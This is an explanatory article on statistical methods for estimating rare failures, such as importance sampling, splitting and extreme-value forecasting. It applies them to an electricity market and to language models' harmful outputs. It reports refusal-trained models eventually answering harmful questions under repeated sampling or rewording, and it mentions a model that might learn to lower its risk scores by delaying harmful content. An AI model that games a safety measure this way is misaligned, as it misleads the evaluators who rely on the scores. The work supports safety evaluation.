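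The operators instead make half of the 10,000 simulated days crises. They now see about 500 blackouts. Crises are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each blackout counts as only 1/5,000 of one. The estimate is

(500 × 1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000 days.

The importance sampling estimate has a margin of error of about 9% at 95% confidence. An ordinary simulation would need about 53 million days to be as precise, so importance sampling reduces the number of runs by a factor of more than 5,000. Running the simulator faster than real time would shorten the wait but leave the number of runs unchanged.

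In general, each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. The operators therefore have to know how common each situation really is. If crises actually happen on one day in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low.

Importance sampling can also miss failures outside the conditions it makes common. Suppose ordinary days have a one in 20,000 chance of a blackout from a cause nobody considered, which raises the true rate to about six in 100,000. There is a 78% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary days in the simulation would have such a blackout. The operators would then report about one-sixth of the true rate, still with a margin of error of about 9%. If the simulator leaves out the cause, for instance because its agents never receive updates, no number of runs will reveal it.

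### Rare outputs from language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied rare-event methods to small language models. Researchers had already used such methods on image classifiers and self-driving software. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model given random text would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

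One approach used importance sampling to search for inputs that would produce the token. The other, activation extrapolation, avoided this search. Its main version split each of the model's internal states into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them into billions of artificial states. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because some outputs are very hard to trigger on purpose. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen value, but treating the function as random makes the probability of that value easy to calculate.

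Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the input searches often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an assessor wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu adapted another technique, multilevel splitting, which makes near misses useful. In the electricity market, it would start with 1,000 simulated days, keep the 100 that came closest to a blackout, and start 1,000 new simulations from copies of them. If one run in ten reaches each new level and a blackout is six levels away, its probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs, while the rule of three would require 3 million runs without a blackout to set an upper limit of one in a million. The near misses no longer cancel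 out because the simulator can continue from each one many times, whereas each happens only once in the real market.

Splitting needs both an accurate simulator and a score for how close each run came to failure. Parulekar and Liu sampled from an approximate model of the language model's internal states, so any errors in that approximation carried over into their estimates. Their method was less biased than the main version of activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. But they point out that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

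### Harmful answers and longer outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied harmful answers rather than single tokens. They put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 attempts at each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

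Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities by changing the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampling answers from the altered model, and reweighting them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

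Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Llama, the estimate rose to 28%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the largest efficiency gain, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 95% of estimates for these tokens were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true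 value.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores complete outputs by making a series of small changes to them. The method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their test shows how a search can miss an event known to be possible.

Long outputs make importance sampling harder because the weights multiply at every step. If the altered model makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely, the whole output becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. Some outputs then get very large weights and others get weights near zero, so a few samples can determine the estimate. Yang and colleagues monitor how much the weights vary, but they warn that the weights can look stable even when the altered model has missed an entire way for the event to happen.

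### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, proposes extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the test. For each prompt, the team measures the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, which gives them information even if the behaviour never appears.

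They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores

ln S ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In this invented example, the exponent of p halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

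| Number of prompts | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but could predict from the trend that one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

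Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that can be calculated directly from the model. In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that prompts in use would resemble those in the test.

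Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

One possible reason is that a small test set can leave out a rare kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, compared with 6% for a set of 891. If the small set contained none, the line fitted to it would describe only the milder prompts.

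Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 on new tasks. They caution that a model trained this way might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful content later in its response. They therefore recommend checking it with measurements that were not used in training.

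### Several agents at once

None of these studies estimated how often interacting agents fail together. Jones and colleagues tested one model on separate prompts. Angell and colleagues left multi-turn conversations, which they say would require a simulated user, to future work. Estimating failures between agents would require realistic simulations of all the other agents, and the weights would multiply across every message an altered agent sent.

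Extrapolation has a further problem when agents react to each other. Suppose the electricity market blacks out if agents withdraw 60% of its supply within a few minutes. The operators record the largest withdrawal each day for 1,000 days:

| Largest withdrawal in a day | How often |
|---|---|
| At least 4% of supply | One day in 10 |
| At least 8% | One day in 100 |
| At least 12% | One day in 1,000 |

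Each extra four percentage points makes a withdrawal ten times rarer. Extending the trend puts a 60% withdrawal at once in 10¹⁵ days, far longer than the age of the universe. But if the remaining agents respond to the shortage by withdrawing too once 15% of the supply has gone, every withdrawal of 15% becomes a blackout. On the same trend, that would happen about every 5,600 days, or 15 years. The 1,000 days contain no sign of this tipping point because no withdrawal reached it.

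### Checking the estimate

The operators could look for the tipping point in a simulator. If a simulated market collapsed at 15%, they could replay the event and check whether the real agents would respond the same way. Finding a failure this way would be useful even if its estimated rate were wrong. A low estimated rate is much harder to trust, because the operators would need another measurement to compare it with.

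Researchers who tested these methods on language models had reference values, but only because they chose events they could measure in another way:

| Study | Rarest event checked | Source of the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | About 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers to each question |
| Yang and colleagues | About 1 in a billion | Token probabilities read directly from the model |
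| Jones and colleagues | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Measuring all 90,000 |

Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so even their reference values were rough for the rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability that low with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary runs. They avoided those runs by adding up the model's probability of producing the token at each step. No such shortcut exists for most harmful actions, such as an agent deleting a database.

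Angell and colleagues also reported probabilities as low as five in a trillion, but their 10,000 samples per question were far too few to confirm such low estimates. They excluded from the comparison any question whose samples contained no harmful answers. A method that works for events as common as one in 10,000 may also work for much rarer ones, but assuming so is another extrapolation.

Assessors would have to check the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, the simulator or the fitted line against actual catastrophes, and catastrophic failures between agents have hardly ever happened. If a simulator predicted one blackout in 30 years, confirming from the market itself that blackouts are no more frequent than that would still take 90 years without one.
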